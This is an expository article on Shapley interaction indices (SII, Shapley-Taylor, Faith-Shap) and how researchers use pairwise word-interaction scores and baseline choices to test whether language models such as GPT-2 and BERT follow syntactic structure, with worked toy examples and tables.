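# Shapley interaction scores and the recovery of syntactic structure from language models

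## Pair scores and sentence structure: the basic ideas

A Shapley interaction score measures how much two words of an input jointly change a language model's output, beyond what each does alone. The score comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who cooperate might divide what they earn. Since about 2020, several groups of researchers have computed such scores, or closely related ones, for the words of English sentences and compared the results with a grammarian's analysis, to find out whether a model that was never taught grammar still puts sentences together along grammatical lines.

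*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) recounts how older, rule-based systems derived the meaning of a sentence from an explicit parse tree. These systems required a great deal of expert annotation and had trouble with unfamiliar constructions. Neural networks replaced them and did much better, but any grammar a network has learned is stored in its weights and can't be read off directly. Interaction scores are one way to look for it, by changing the input and observing the output.

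### Tokens and language models

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the individual units the model takes as input. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer ones are split into several.

An autoregressive language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, learns to predict the next token from the tokens to its left. A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, learns to fill in a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. Both kinds compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in their vocabulary and convert these scores into probabilities. Researchers can also train a model further to label whole sentences, for instance as praise or criticism, or as acceptable or unacceptable English. The output of interest is then the score for a label.

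### Dividing the output among the words

Feature attribution assigns each input token a share of the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods all approximate that output as a constant plus one number per input.

An invented example shows what such numbers capture. Suppose a sentiment model reads the phrase "not very good" and returns one number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. A coalition is the subset of words left in the input while the others are absent, and the value function v(S) is the model's output when only the words in coalition S are present. Three words make eight coalitions:

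- v(none) = 0, v(not) = 0, v(very) = 0, v(good) = 4
- v(not, very) = 0, v(not, good) = −2, v(very, good) = 6, v(all) = −1

In "not very good", the word "good" alone is praise, "very" strengthens it, and "not" turns it into criticism. The full phrase is mild criticism, but "not" and "very" express neither praise nor criticism without "good".

How much of the final −1 belongs to "good"? It adds 4 when it enters an empty input and takes away 1 when it joins "not very". The Shapley value averages over all such situations. In the words of Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, it is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a word i in an input of n words the formula is

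φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, |S| is the number of words in S, and the exclamation mark denotes the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The weights look forbidding, but they have a simple meaning. Let the words enter the input one at a time, in every possible order, note what word i changes on entering, and take the plain average.

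Three words have six possible orders. "Good" comes first in two of them and adds 4 each time. In one order it follows "not" alone and changes the output by −2, and in another it follows "very" alone and adds 6. In the other two it comes last and changes the output by −1 each time. The average is (4 + 4 − 2 + 6 − 1 − 1) / 6 = 1.67. The same procedure gives −3.33 for "not" and 0.67 for "very", and the three shares add up to −1, the output for the full phrase.

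Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The shares must sum to the model's output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every context. This is a strong argument for the Shapley value over other ways of scoring single words, but it does not establish that single-word scores are enough.

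In "not very good", the Shapley value of 1.67 for "good" combines the word's own positive sense with its interactions with "not" and "very". Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, make this criticism of attribution methods in general. A word may get a large score because of its own effect or because of its interactions with neighbouring words, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The table shows how much information Shapley values leave out by comparing the toy model with two other models that have identical Shapley values.

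| Words present | Toy model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −3.33 | −4.33 |
| very | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| good | 4 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| not, very | 0 | −2.67 | −2.67 |
| not, good | −2 | −1.67 | −2.67 |
| very, good | 6 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| all | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model A is additive, meaning each word contributes a fixed amount regardless of which other words are present. In model B, "good" also contributes a fixed amount, but "not" and "very" together yield 2 more than the sum of their separate effects. In all three models, the shares are 1.67 for "good", −3.33 for "not" and 0.67 for "very", so the shares alone don't show whether any words interact, or which ones do.

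The coalition values show how pairs of words interact. In the toy model, "not" alone contributes 0 and "good" alone contributes 4, so an additive model would return 4 for the pair. The toy model returns −2, a gap of −6. The gap is +2 for "very" and "good", and 0 for "not" and "very", at least when "good" is absent. Interaction indices, the formulas that turn such gaps into one score per pair, must also account for contexts where other words are present.

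### Heads and constituents

Linguists describe sentence structure in two main ways. One is the dependency tree, in which every word but one is attached to another word, called its head or parent. In "not very good", "good" is the head of both other words, so the tree has two links, good–not and good–very. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 for each linked pair and 2 for "not" and "very", although they are adjacent. Syntactic distance can differ more from distance in word order when sentences are longer. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, use the sentence "Socrates asked the student trick questions", in which "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

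The other description groups words into constituents, units that nest inside larger units. Here the phrase has the structure (not (very good)), where "very good" is the inner constituent and "not" applies to all of it.

The two descriptions lead to different expectations about a model. In the dependency tree, "not" and "very" are equally close to "good", but in the constituent structure "very" is closer. Someone who used the constituents to predict the strength of interactions would therefore expect the strongest interaction between "very" and "good", but in the toy model the gap for "not" and "good" is three times as large. A researcher has to decide which kind of structure to look for before calling a result a match.

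### Why grammar might show up as non-additivity

The idea of looking for phrases in a network's non-additive behaviour took shape in work on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), older models that read text one word at a time and carry a running summary, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which splits the hidden state into a part due to a chosen phrase alone and a part that involves other words. The split is possible because an LSTM multiplies signals from the current word with signals from the earlier context. The method approximates each signal as a sum and multiplies out the products. Terms that come from the phrase alone make up the first part, and all other terms, including those that mix the phrase with other words, go into the second. The approximation averages over orderings,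 as the Shapley value does.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on restaurant and film reviews. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", four earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, because the whole phrase is negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, as a reader would.

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations*, then measured the interdependence of two words by taking their contribution as a pair, subtracting each word's separate contribution, and dividing the size of the leftover by the size of the pair's contribution. They reasoned from how a model might build up meaning. In "The chimney sweep has sick lungs", a model that composes locally would first combine the words of "the chimney sweep" and those of "sick lungs",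 then join the results to "has". "Chimney" and "sweep" can affect each other because they are combined in the same operation, whereas "chimney" and "has" are never combined directly.

The hypothesis under test is that if a model composes meaning along grammatical links, linked words should have stronger non-additive effects on its output than unlinked words. Saphra and Lopez found that in their one-layer LSTM, the remainder tended to shrink as syntactic distance grew, even among pairs equally far apart in the sentence. They also pointed out that their measure needs no extra training. The usual way to find syntax inside a network is to train a second, smaller model (a probe) to read it out, and one then has to ask how much the probe learned by itself.

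### Why the hypothesis could fail

Nothing in mathematics ties grammar to non-additivity, and the connection can break in both directions.

A model may use syntax additively. For example, after the words "The dogs near the gate", a model should prefer "bark" to "barks". If it raises its preference for "bark" by a fixed 3 points whenever the second word is a plural noun, and the other words have no effect, then the correct noun governs the verb but every pair of words has an interaction of exactly zero. Additive shortcuts can also be quite accurate. On a collection of film reviews, Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM classified 87.2% correctly, and a logistic regression that adds up evidence from the words reached 83.2%. When a sum does nearly as well, training puts little pressure on a network to learn something more complicated.

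It may also combine words that have no syntactic link. Neighbouring words tend to interact more than distant ones, regardless of grammar. Saphra and Lopez found this in their LSTM, and Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) found it in GPT-2 and BERT in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. Since grammatically linked words are often close together, a model with no syntax could still produce scores that look syntactic. Jumelet and Zuidema state that their own test assumes a word should interact strongly with its parent, and they expect other interactions to play a role as well.

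Idioms make a high score even harder to interpret, because it can reflect either grammatical composition or a fixed expression. "Slice of cake" breaks down into the meanings of its words, but "piece of cake", in the sense of an easy task, does not, so Saphra and Lopez expect strong interaction in the idiom. A strong interaction between a modifier and its head is also supposed to show that the model composes the phrase by its grammar, though Singhvi and colleagues observe that plain addition is itself a perfectly regular form of composition.

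Saphra and Lopez seem to have wavered over what the alternative to their hypothesis predicts. In their April 2020 paper, they wrote that a flat structure, in which all the words of a sentence combine at once, could leave a simple sum of word meanings. In the October 2020 version, they wrote that a flat structure could instead force the model to memorise, and so break the assumption that each word has an independent meaning. Missing structure would therefore lead to low interaction everywhere on the first account, but might lead to high interaction on the second. This makes the comparison between linked and unlinked pairs more informative than the general level of the scores.

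### From a sentence to a comparison with a parse

To test the hypothesis on a real model, researchers remove words, score pairs, estimate the scores when exact computation is impractical, and compare the result with a parse. The first two steps have a close parallel in ordinary feature attribution. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, described 26 existing methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Jumelet and Zuidema extended this scheme from single features to interactions.

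Most models cannot accept an input with words missing at arbitrary positions, so the researcher must replace each removed word with something, called the baseline. The baseline may be a vector of zeros, a word sampled from a corpus, or a padding token, which is normally used to lengthen short inputs. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), the preprint of Singhvi and colleagues' later paper, used padding. The researcher must also choose which model output to measure. With real models, either choice can change the scores, though a toy value such as v(not, good) = −2 doesn't show either one.

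The Shapley interaction index is a formula that gives each pair of words in a sentence a score. A sentence of 14 words has 91 pairs. Game theorists had the formula long before anybody applied it to language. Jumelet and Zuidema trace it to Owen in 1972 and to Grabisch and Roubens in 1999.

Computing the scores requires outputs for many coalitions, and each additional word doubles the number of coalitions, from 8 for the toy phrase to 16,384 for 14 words and more than a million for 20. Jumelet and Zuidema kept their English sentences to 14 words to compute the Shapley-based scores exactly. Singhvi and colleagues cut theirs off at 20 tokens and estimated the scores from a random sample of orderings.

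For the last step, both teams took dependency trees from spaCy, a widely used parsing program. A parser's words do not always match a model's tokens, so Jumelet and Zuidema dropped sentences in which the tokenizer had split a word, while Singhvi and colleagues gave overlapping tokens a syntactic distance of zero. To compare the scores with the trees, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each word's interaction with its parent against its interactions with the other words, while Singhvi and colleagues correlated the scores with syntactic distance.

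A good match between the scores and the parse makes an explanation plausible to a person who knows grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema insist that faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, is a separate matter. In English, nobody knows for certain which structure a model has to use, so a poor match could come from the model, the score or the choice of parse. They therefore began with artificial languages whose rules they wrote themselves, and trained small networks on them until the networks made no mistakes.

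## How Shapley interaction indices score a pair of words

The gap of −6 for "not" and "good" in the toy model is an example of the pair difference, the quantity that every Shapley interaction index averages. For two words i and j, and a coalition S that contains neither of them, the formula is

Δij(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The coalition S is the context for words i and j. The pair difference is what i adds to the output when j is present, minus what i adds when j is absent. It is zero if j does not change what i adds.

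A pair's difference can change with context. For "not" and "good", it is −6 when "very" is absent and −1 − 0 − 6 + 0 = −7 when "very" is present. For "very" and "good", it is 2 without "not" and 1 with it, and for "not" and "very", it is 0 without "good" and −1 with it. In a 14-word sentence, each pair has 4,096 contexts, so an index has to combine 4,096 differences into one score.

### Möbius coefficients

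All three pair differences fall by exactly 1 when the third word is added, because the toy model contains an effect of −1 that appears only when all three words are present.

Möbius coefficients isolate such effects. The coefficient of a set of words is the output for that set, minus everything its smaller subsets already explain:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. For a pair, this is the pair difference in the empty context. For three words, the formula takes the output for all three, subtracts the outputs for the pairs, adds back those for the single words, and subtracts the output for the empty input. In the toy model that is −1 − (0 − 2 + 6) + (0 + 0 + 4) − 0 = −1.

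The coefficients are 4 for "good", −6 for "not" and "good", 2 for "very" and "good", −1 for all three words, and 0 for every other subset. A coalition's output is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets. For "very good" that is 4 + 2 = 6, and for the whole phrase it is 4 − 6 + 2 − 1 = −1.

The coefficients also distinguish the models that had identical Shapley values. In model A, only single words have nonzero coefficients. In model B, the pair "not" and "very" also has a coefficient of 2.

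Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call the Möbius transform a principled way to separate pure interactions, but note that researchers have turned to more compact indices because of its size. A 14-word sentence has 16,384 coefficients, and only 91 of them belong to pairs. Keeping only those 91 would measure each pair in an otherwise empty input, whereas language models normally read whole sentences. The alternative is to count the effects of larger groups of words towards the pairs, and the indices differ in how they do this.

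### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index (SII) averages the pair difference as follows:

SII(i, j) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ) × Δij(S)

These weights also come from a random ordering, with i and j kept together as a single unit among the other words. SII is the average pair difference over all such orderings, where the context is the words that come before the unit. Every context size therefore has the same total weight. With three words, the remaining word comes before the pair half the time, so SII is the simple average of the pair differences with and without that word. It is −6.5 for "not" and "good", 1.5 for "very" and "good", and −0.5 for "not" and "very".

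A second description of SII goes back to *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972), which extended a game from coalitions to a function on a cube. Each point of the cube can be read as a list of probabilities that each player is present. If every word other than "not" and "good" is present with the same probability x, the expected pair difference for those two words is −6 − x. SII is the average of this difference as x runs evenly from 0 to 1.

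Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, used axioms to single out this average, starting with three. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The dummy axiom means that a word that adds the same amount in every context has no interactions. Symmetry means that words with interchangeable roles in the model get equal scores. Many indices satisfy all three, so Roubens and Grabisch added a recursive axiom, which ties the score of a pair to the Shapley values of single words.

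Under the recursive axiom, the SII score for a pair is the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present minus its Shapley value in a game where j is always absent. In the toy model, "good" has a Shapley value of −1.5 when "not" is always present and 5 when "not" is always absent. The difference is −6.5, which matches the result from the formula. An SII score is perhaps easiest to understand as the change in one word's average contribution when the other word is present.

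### The Shapley-Taylor index and the demand for a fixed total

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) objected that SII scores don't divide up any total. The Shapley values of single words already add up to the full output minus the empty output, so any pair scores are in addition to that difference. They replaced the recursive axiom with efficiency, which requires the scores for single words and pairs together to add up to the difference.

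Several indices satisfy efficiency, so the interaction distribution axiom narrows the choice. It applies to a model that returns a constant when every word of some set is present and zero otherwise. If the set has three or more words and the explanation stops at pairs, single words score zero and the pairs within the set share the whole constant.

The only index that meets these conditions is the Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII). A single word's score is just v(i) − v(none). For a pair, the formula is

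STII(i, j) = (2/n) Σ Δij(S) / C(n − 1, |S|)

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| items from n − 1. Here, too, there is an equivalent random ordering, but without glue. Shuffle all the words separately, and take the pair difference in the context of the words that precede both i and j. "Very" comes before both "not" and "good" in one third of the orderings, so their score is two thirds of −6 plus one third of −7, or −6.33. The other pairs get 1.67 and −0.33.

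### The faithful index

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, kept efficiency but considered the interaction distribution axiom unnatural. They started instead from a known property of Shapley values, which are the best additive approximation to v under a certain weighting of the coalitions. The faithful Shapley interaction index extends the approximation to pairs. Its scores minimise

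Σ μ(S) × ( v(S) − sum of the scores of all words and pairs in S )²

with μ(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) |S| (n − |S|) ) for every coalition except the empty and the full one, where the fit must be exact. Tsai and colleagues proved that no other index of this least-squares kind satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency together. The pair scores are again a weighted average of pair differences:

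Faithful(i, j) = Σ ( 6 (|S| + 1)! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ) × Δij(S)

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in the debate about explanations. The index is faithful to the value function v, which depends on what the researcher substitutes for a missing word.

With three words, the weights are one half and one half, so the pair scores equal those of SII. The single-word scores don't.

| | SII | STII | Faithful index |
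|---|---|---|---|
| not–good | −6.5 | −6.33 | −6.5 |
| very–good | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| not–very | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| good | 1.67 | 4 | 4.17 |
| not | −3.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| very | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Sum | −6.5 | −1 | −1 |

The STII and faithful columns each add up to v(all) = −1. The SII column, which lists the Shapley values as single-word scores, adds up to −6.5. The faithful scores predict 4.17 for "good" and −2.17 for "not good", where the model returns 4 and −2. Their predictions are off by the same sixth of a point for every one-word and two-word coalition. The STII scores match the model's output exactly for single words and are off by a third of a point for each pair.

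Dhamdhere and colleagues mention that SII can be repaired by subtracting half of each of a word's pair scores from its Shapley value. For "good" this gives 1.67 + 2.5 = 4.17, and the column then adds up to −1. Baniecki and colleagues prove the reverse relation, that a word's own score plus half of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. Under STII, the 1.67 for "good" splits into 4 for the word itself and −2.33 for its half of the interactions with "not" and "very", a breakdown that the Shapley value alone doesn't provide.

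The two pairs with the largest scores in magnitude in every column are "not" with "good" and "very" with "good", the two links of the dependency tree. This follows from how the toy model was built. It has sizeable effects for those two pairs, no pairwise effect for "not" and "very", and a three-word effect too small to change the order.

### How larger effects reach the pairs

When no effect involves more than two words, every index gives the same pair scores. Kim and Lee (2026) state this in *TT-FSI* for the faithful index, which then recovers v exactly, and Dhamdhere and colleagues note that SII and STII give the same pair scores in this case. The indices therefore differ on pairs only because of effects that involve three or more words. The table gives the share of such an effect that each pair within it receives, derived from the formulas.

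| Words in the effect | SII | STII | Faithful index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/45 | 3/55 |

Under STII, the shares of all the pairs add up to the effect. Under SII they add up to more, 1.5 times the effect for three words and five times for ten. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this inflation and show that it can distort the repaired single-word scores. Their example is a model that adds 1 for each of three words and c for all three together. One would expect each word to score 1. They give the repaired SII score as 1 − c/3, though their definition yields 1 − c/6. Either way, the score is negative when c is large enough. The faithful index also gives 1 − c/6, so an index can satisfy efficiency and still have this problem.

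When the scores are compared with a parse, the order of the pairs matters more than the total. SII can change that order because it raises the scores of pairs inside large effects more than those of pairs with an effect of their own.

A small change to the toy model can make the indices rank the pairs differently. Suppose the model treats "not very" on its own as the start of a complaint and returns −5 instead of 0, while its other outputs stay the same. SII and the faithful index now give −4 for "not" and "good", 4 for "very" and "good", and −3 for "not" and "very", so the dependency links still rank first by absolute value. STII gives −4.67, 3.33 and −3.67, which moves the unlinked pair "not" and "very" into second place. Two people with the same eight outputs would therefore disagree about whether the model follows the dependency tree if one used SII and the other used STII.

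The indices weight contexts differently. For a pair in a 14-word sentence, SII puts 7.7% of its weight on the empty context and the same on the context of all 12 other words. STII puts 14.3% on the empty context and 1.1% on the full one. The faithful index puts 2.9% on each and more on contexts of medium size. An STII score therefore depends more than the others on fragments of two or three words, where the baseline has replaced nearly every word and the input looks least like normal text.

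The indices can disagree even on the sign of a pair's score. Tsai and colleagues describe a game in which 11 people work on a task. One person alone earns nothing, and a larger group earns 1 per member minus 0.1 for each pair of members, since any two might fail to cooperate. The pair difference is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 when two or more others are. STII gives each pair a score of 0.1, SII gives 0 and the faithful index gives −0.091. In a second game, about a family that builds wind turbines at falling cost, the faithful index gives 0.07, SII gives −0.12 and STII gives −0.29.

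Tsai and colleagues consider the sign of the faithful index correct in both games because it matches what happens in most groups. That is a fair reading, but both games behave unusually in the smallest groups, to which the faithful index gives little weight. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose an example that favours STII, a majority vote among three voters. The pair difference is 1 without the third voter and −1 with the third voter. SII averages these to zero, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unexpected for a game that is all about cooperation, while STII gives each pair a third. The faithful index also gives each pair zero, but it gives each single voter a third. None of these scores seems to be an error. Each is a correct average, and the choice between them depends on which contexts a researcher cares about.

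### The same film reviews under three indices

Tsai and colleagues also compared the indices on real text. They used a BERT model that reads the first two sentences of a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. The model's accuracy is 82%. They formed the coalitions by deleting words outright, and they published the highest-scoring entries under each index for five reviews. The table shows the two pairs with the largest scores by magnitude and identifies each review by its opening words.

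| Review | Faithful index | STII | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have Never forgot" | never–forgot 0.818; never–life −0.106 | never–forgot 1.077; never–life −0.211 | never–forgot 1.166; these–life −0.194 |
| "TWINS EFFECT is" | only–good −0.243; poor–only 0.206 | only–good −0.450; effect–good −0.182 | only–good −0.280; a–only −0.259 |
| "I rented this movie" | headache–instead 0.252; rented–instead 0.085 | headache–instead 0.268; view–instead −0.178 | headache–instead 0.333; easy–I −0.248 |
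| "Truly appalling waste" | appalling–waste 0.257; waste–tried 0.167 | appalling–waste 0.298; truly–waste −0.296 | tried–watch −0.365; appalling–waste 0.293 |
| "I still remember" | blown–away 0.293; remember–blown −0.158 | blown–away 0.345; the–first 0.191 | blown–away 0.318; was–remember 0.237 |

The indices agree on the strongest pair in four of the five reviews. The exception is "Truly appalling waste of space", where SII ranks "tried" and "watch" first, a pair that is missing from the top fifteen entries of the other two indices. Two indices have the same second-place pair only in the first review.

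The definitions may be only part of the explanation, because the scores are estimates. The fourth review has 29 words and therefore more than 500 million coalitions, so Tsai and colleagues estimated the scores from a few thousand samples. For the faithful index they used a regression that pushes small scores towards zero, and for SII and STII they averaged over random orderings. SII was the slowest of the three to converge in their tests, so "tried" and "watch" could rank first by chance. Scores can also vary within one index. *Faith-Shap* gives "only" and "good" a faithful score of −0.375 in the main text and −0.243 in the appendix, with the same stated settings.

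The top pairs also don't always match grammatical dependencies. "Appalling" depends on "waste", and "watch" on "tried", so either top pair in the fourth review would pass a dependency test. But in "the only good element", all three indices rank "only" and "good" first, though both words would normally attach to "element", which puts them two links apart. Tsai and colleagues picked these five reviews because they were interesting, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

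### What the sign means

A positive score means that one word increases the other's contribution to the output, and a negative score means that one word decreases the other's contribution. The sign depends on which output is measured. If Tsai and colleagues had measured the probability of a negative review instead, every interaction would have kept its size but changed its sign.

A positive interaction score can arise in several ways and doesn't always mean that a pair of words expresses praise. "Never" and "forgot" each have negative scores, but together they have a large positive interaction because "never" reverses the effect of "forgot", as in a film that one never forgot. "Headache" and "instead" also have negative scores, and their interaction is positive without any reversal, because each word lowers the predicted sentiment less when the other is present than it does alone. "Blown"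 and "away" have a positive interaction because they depend on each other for their meaning. Telling these cases apart requires the single-word scores as well as the sign of the interaction.

The indices are not equally useful for that purpose. Tsai and colleagues point out that an STII single-word score is only the model's reaction to a one-word review, and that Shapley values are not directly comparable with SII pair scores. This objection matters less for studies that use only pair scores, as most comparisons with syntax do.

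Dhamdhere and colleagues found similar variety when they ran STII on a smaller sentiment network. In a review that starts "A crisp psychological drama", the interaction between "A" and "crisp" made up 0.48 of the total change in the output, though "A" had almost no effect on its own. They concluded that "crisp" affects the network's output more strongly at the start of a review. The score is positive, like that of an intensifier such as "very", but it comes from the position of "crisp" rather than from grammar.

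Dependency links have no sign, so researchers who compare scores with a tree often use only the scores' absolute values. This is necessary in the toy model, where "not" and "good" have by far the strongest interaction of the three pairs but the lowest signed score, −6.5. The evaluation that Jumelet and Zuidema propose ranks interactions from lowest to highest, so its result depends on whether the researcher removes the signs first. Removing them loses the difference between "not", which reverses "good", and "very", which strengthens it.

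The score also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. In the three-way majority vote, the pair differences of 1 and −1 average to an SII of zero, but averaging their absolute values gives 1. Averaging first measures a consistent effect, while taking absolute values first measures any departure from additivity, even one that changes direction with the context.

### A norm over the whole output

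A sentiment model returns one number, but a language model returns a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so a given pair of words has a separate interaction score for each token. Adding these scores up is pointless because the total is always 0. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the scores sum to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 over the whole vocabulary.

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the whole vector of interactions in GPT-2 and BERT. It divides the vector's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norm of the output for the intact input. This gives one non-negative number per pair, without having to choose which token to look at.

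Very different effects can get the same score because the score is only the norm of a vector. Suppose one pair of words raises the probability of "is" by 0.1 and lowers that of "are" by 0.1, beyond what the two words do separately. Suppose another pair raises a hundred unrelated tokens by 0.01 each and lowers a hundred others by 0.01 each. Both vectors have a norm of 0.14. The first interaction looks like verb agreement and the second might be a vague change of topic, but only the full vectors would show this difference.

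Dividing by the output's norm also raises scores when the model is unsure of its prediction. An output that puts nearly all its probability on one token has a norm close to 1, while an output spread evenly over a hundred tokens has a norm of 0.1, so the same interaction vector scores ten times as high in the second case. This doesn't change the ranking of pairs within a single prediction, because every pair has the same divisor. Across sentences, however, it can make pairs look strongly linked merely because the next token was hard to guess.

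## What it means to remove a word

The formulas for pair scores take v(S) as given. But a language model has no input that means "a word stood here and is now absent", so a researcher has to run it on some other text, and the score depends on the choice of text.

Deleting the word, as Tsai and colleagues did with film reviews, doesn't avoid the problem, because the shortened sentence is also a different text. Removing "very" from "not very good" moves "good" from third place to second and puts it next to "not".

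### Four families of baseline

Let f be the model, x_S the words kept, and x′ the baseline, a replacement sentence that fills the other positions. Jumelet and Zuidema sort baselines into four families by where x′ comes from.

A static baseline is one fixed replacement:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′)

The replacement for removed words can be zeros in place of their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), padding tokens, or mask tokens, which mark the hidden words during a masked model's training. It can also depend on the sentence through a fixed mapping T. For an artificial language of nested brackets, Jumelet and Zuidema swapped round and square brackets, which preserved the nesting but changed every symbol.

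An expected baseline averages over many static ones. The researcher computes the pair's score with one replacement sentence, repeats this with others from a collection D, and takes the mean:

score(i, j) = E[ score(i, j; x′) ], with x′ drawn from D

An interventional baseline moves the average into the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, x′) ], with x′ drawn independently of x_S

The simplest version replaces each missing word with one drawn at random according to word frequency. Jumelet and Zuidema also tried using separate frequencies for each position in the sentence, and sampling all the missing words jointly. For English they took their counts from 100,000 sentences of the Google Books corpus.

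An observational baseline uses the same average, but the replacements have to fit the words that remain:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, x′) | x_S ]

If "dogs" stays in the sentence and its verb is removed, an observational baseline will mostly supply plural verbs, while an interventional baseline can supply any word.

The expected and interventional families overlap because SII, STII and the faithful index are all linear in v. Averaging the scores over replacement sentences therefore gives the same result as scoring the averaged outputs, provided that the sentences come from the same distribution. The results differ if the researcher takes an absolute value or a norm for each replacement sentence before averaging.

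### Two small cases

Suppose an input has two words with the numerical values a and b, and the model multiplies them, so f = a·b. With only two words, the only context is the empty one, and every index equals the pair difference. For a static baseline (a′, b′) it is

ab − ab′ − a′b + a′b′ = (a − a′)(b − b′)

With the same model and the same input, a = b = 1, the score is 1 if both baseline values are 0, 4 if they are −1, and 0 if they are 1. The last score is 0 because replacing a 1 with a 1 removes nothing. In a language model, a baseline that resembles the original words would also tend to give weak interactions. The baseline may resemble some words of a sentence more than others, so it could also change which pair of words ranks first.

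The table compares this model with an additive one, f = a + b, on data where a and b are both +1 or both −1, with equal probability. It gives the values at a = b = 1. The interventional rows use the joint version, so when both words are replaced, their replacements also equal each other.

| | v(none) | v(a) | v(b) | v(a, b) | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, interventional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
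| a + b, observational | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| a·b, interventional | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a·b, observational | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The additive model computes no interaction, so the interventional score is 0. The observational score is −2 because a = 1 implies b = 1, which makes the expected output 2 when either word is present, and adding the other word doesn't change it. If the two words had a correlation of r instead of 1, the observational score would be −2r, so it would change with the data even if the model stayed the same.

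The multiplicative model produces the opposite error. It combines its inputs, but their product is always 1 in this data, so the observational value function is constant and the score is 0.

### What this means for English

English words are strongly correlated, and grammar is one of the main reasons. The earlier model raises its preference for "bark" by 3 points if the second word is a plural noun and ignores everything else. In this example, its input is "These dogs", and the second word is a plural noun in three out of ten texts overall but in every text that starts with "these". Under an interventional baseline, the expected output is 3 with "dogs" and 0.9 without it, whether or not "these" is present, so the pair scores 0. Under an observational baseline, "these" alone also gives 3, so the pair scores 3 − 3 − 3 + 0.9 = −2.1.

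"These" depends on "dogs" in a dependency tree, so the observational score would count as a success in a comparison with the parse, even though the model never uses the word "these". The score reflects the structure of English rather than that of the model. An observational baseline always mixes the structure of the text with that of the model, and the scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

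As models improve, observational scores depend more on the text and less on the model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider a classifier whose probabilities approach the true ones. Its observational value function then approaches p(y | x_S), the true probability of the label y given the words kept, which does not depend on the model. They checked this on survey data with a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and computed Shapley values from the accuracies of these forests. The results agreed with the observational values of the original forest. Two language models whose probabilities are both close to the true ones would likewise get nearly the same observational scores,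 even if their internal workings were quite different.

### Arguments for breaking the correlation

Lundberg and Lee defined the value function observationally and used the interventional version only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version is the right quantity.

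Janzing and colleagues base their argument on causation, distinguishing an object's true features from the numbers a program receives as input. The inputs cause the program's output, and an experimenter can set one input without affecting the rest, even though the features themselves may depend on one another in the world. The remaining inputs should therefore keep their usual joint distribution, including their correlations with one another, regardless of the value the experimenter sets. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that this reasoning holds only if one ignores how features affect one another in the real world. If one includes those effects, an intervention no longer reduces to independent sampling.

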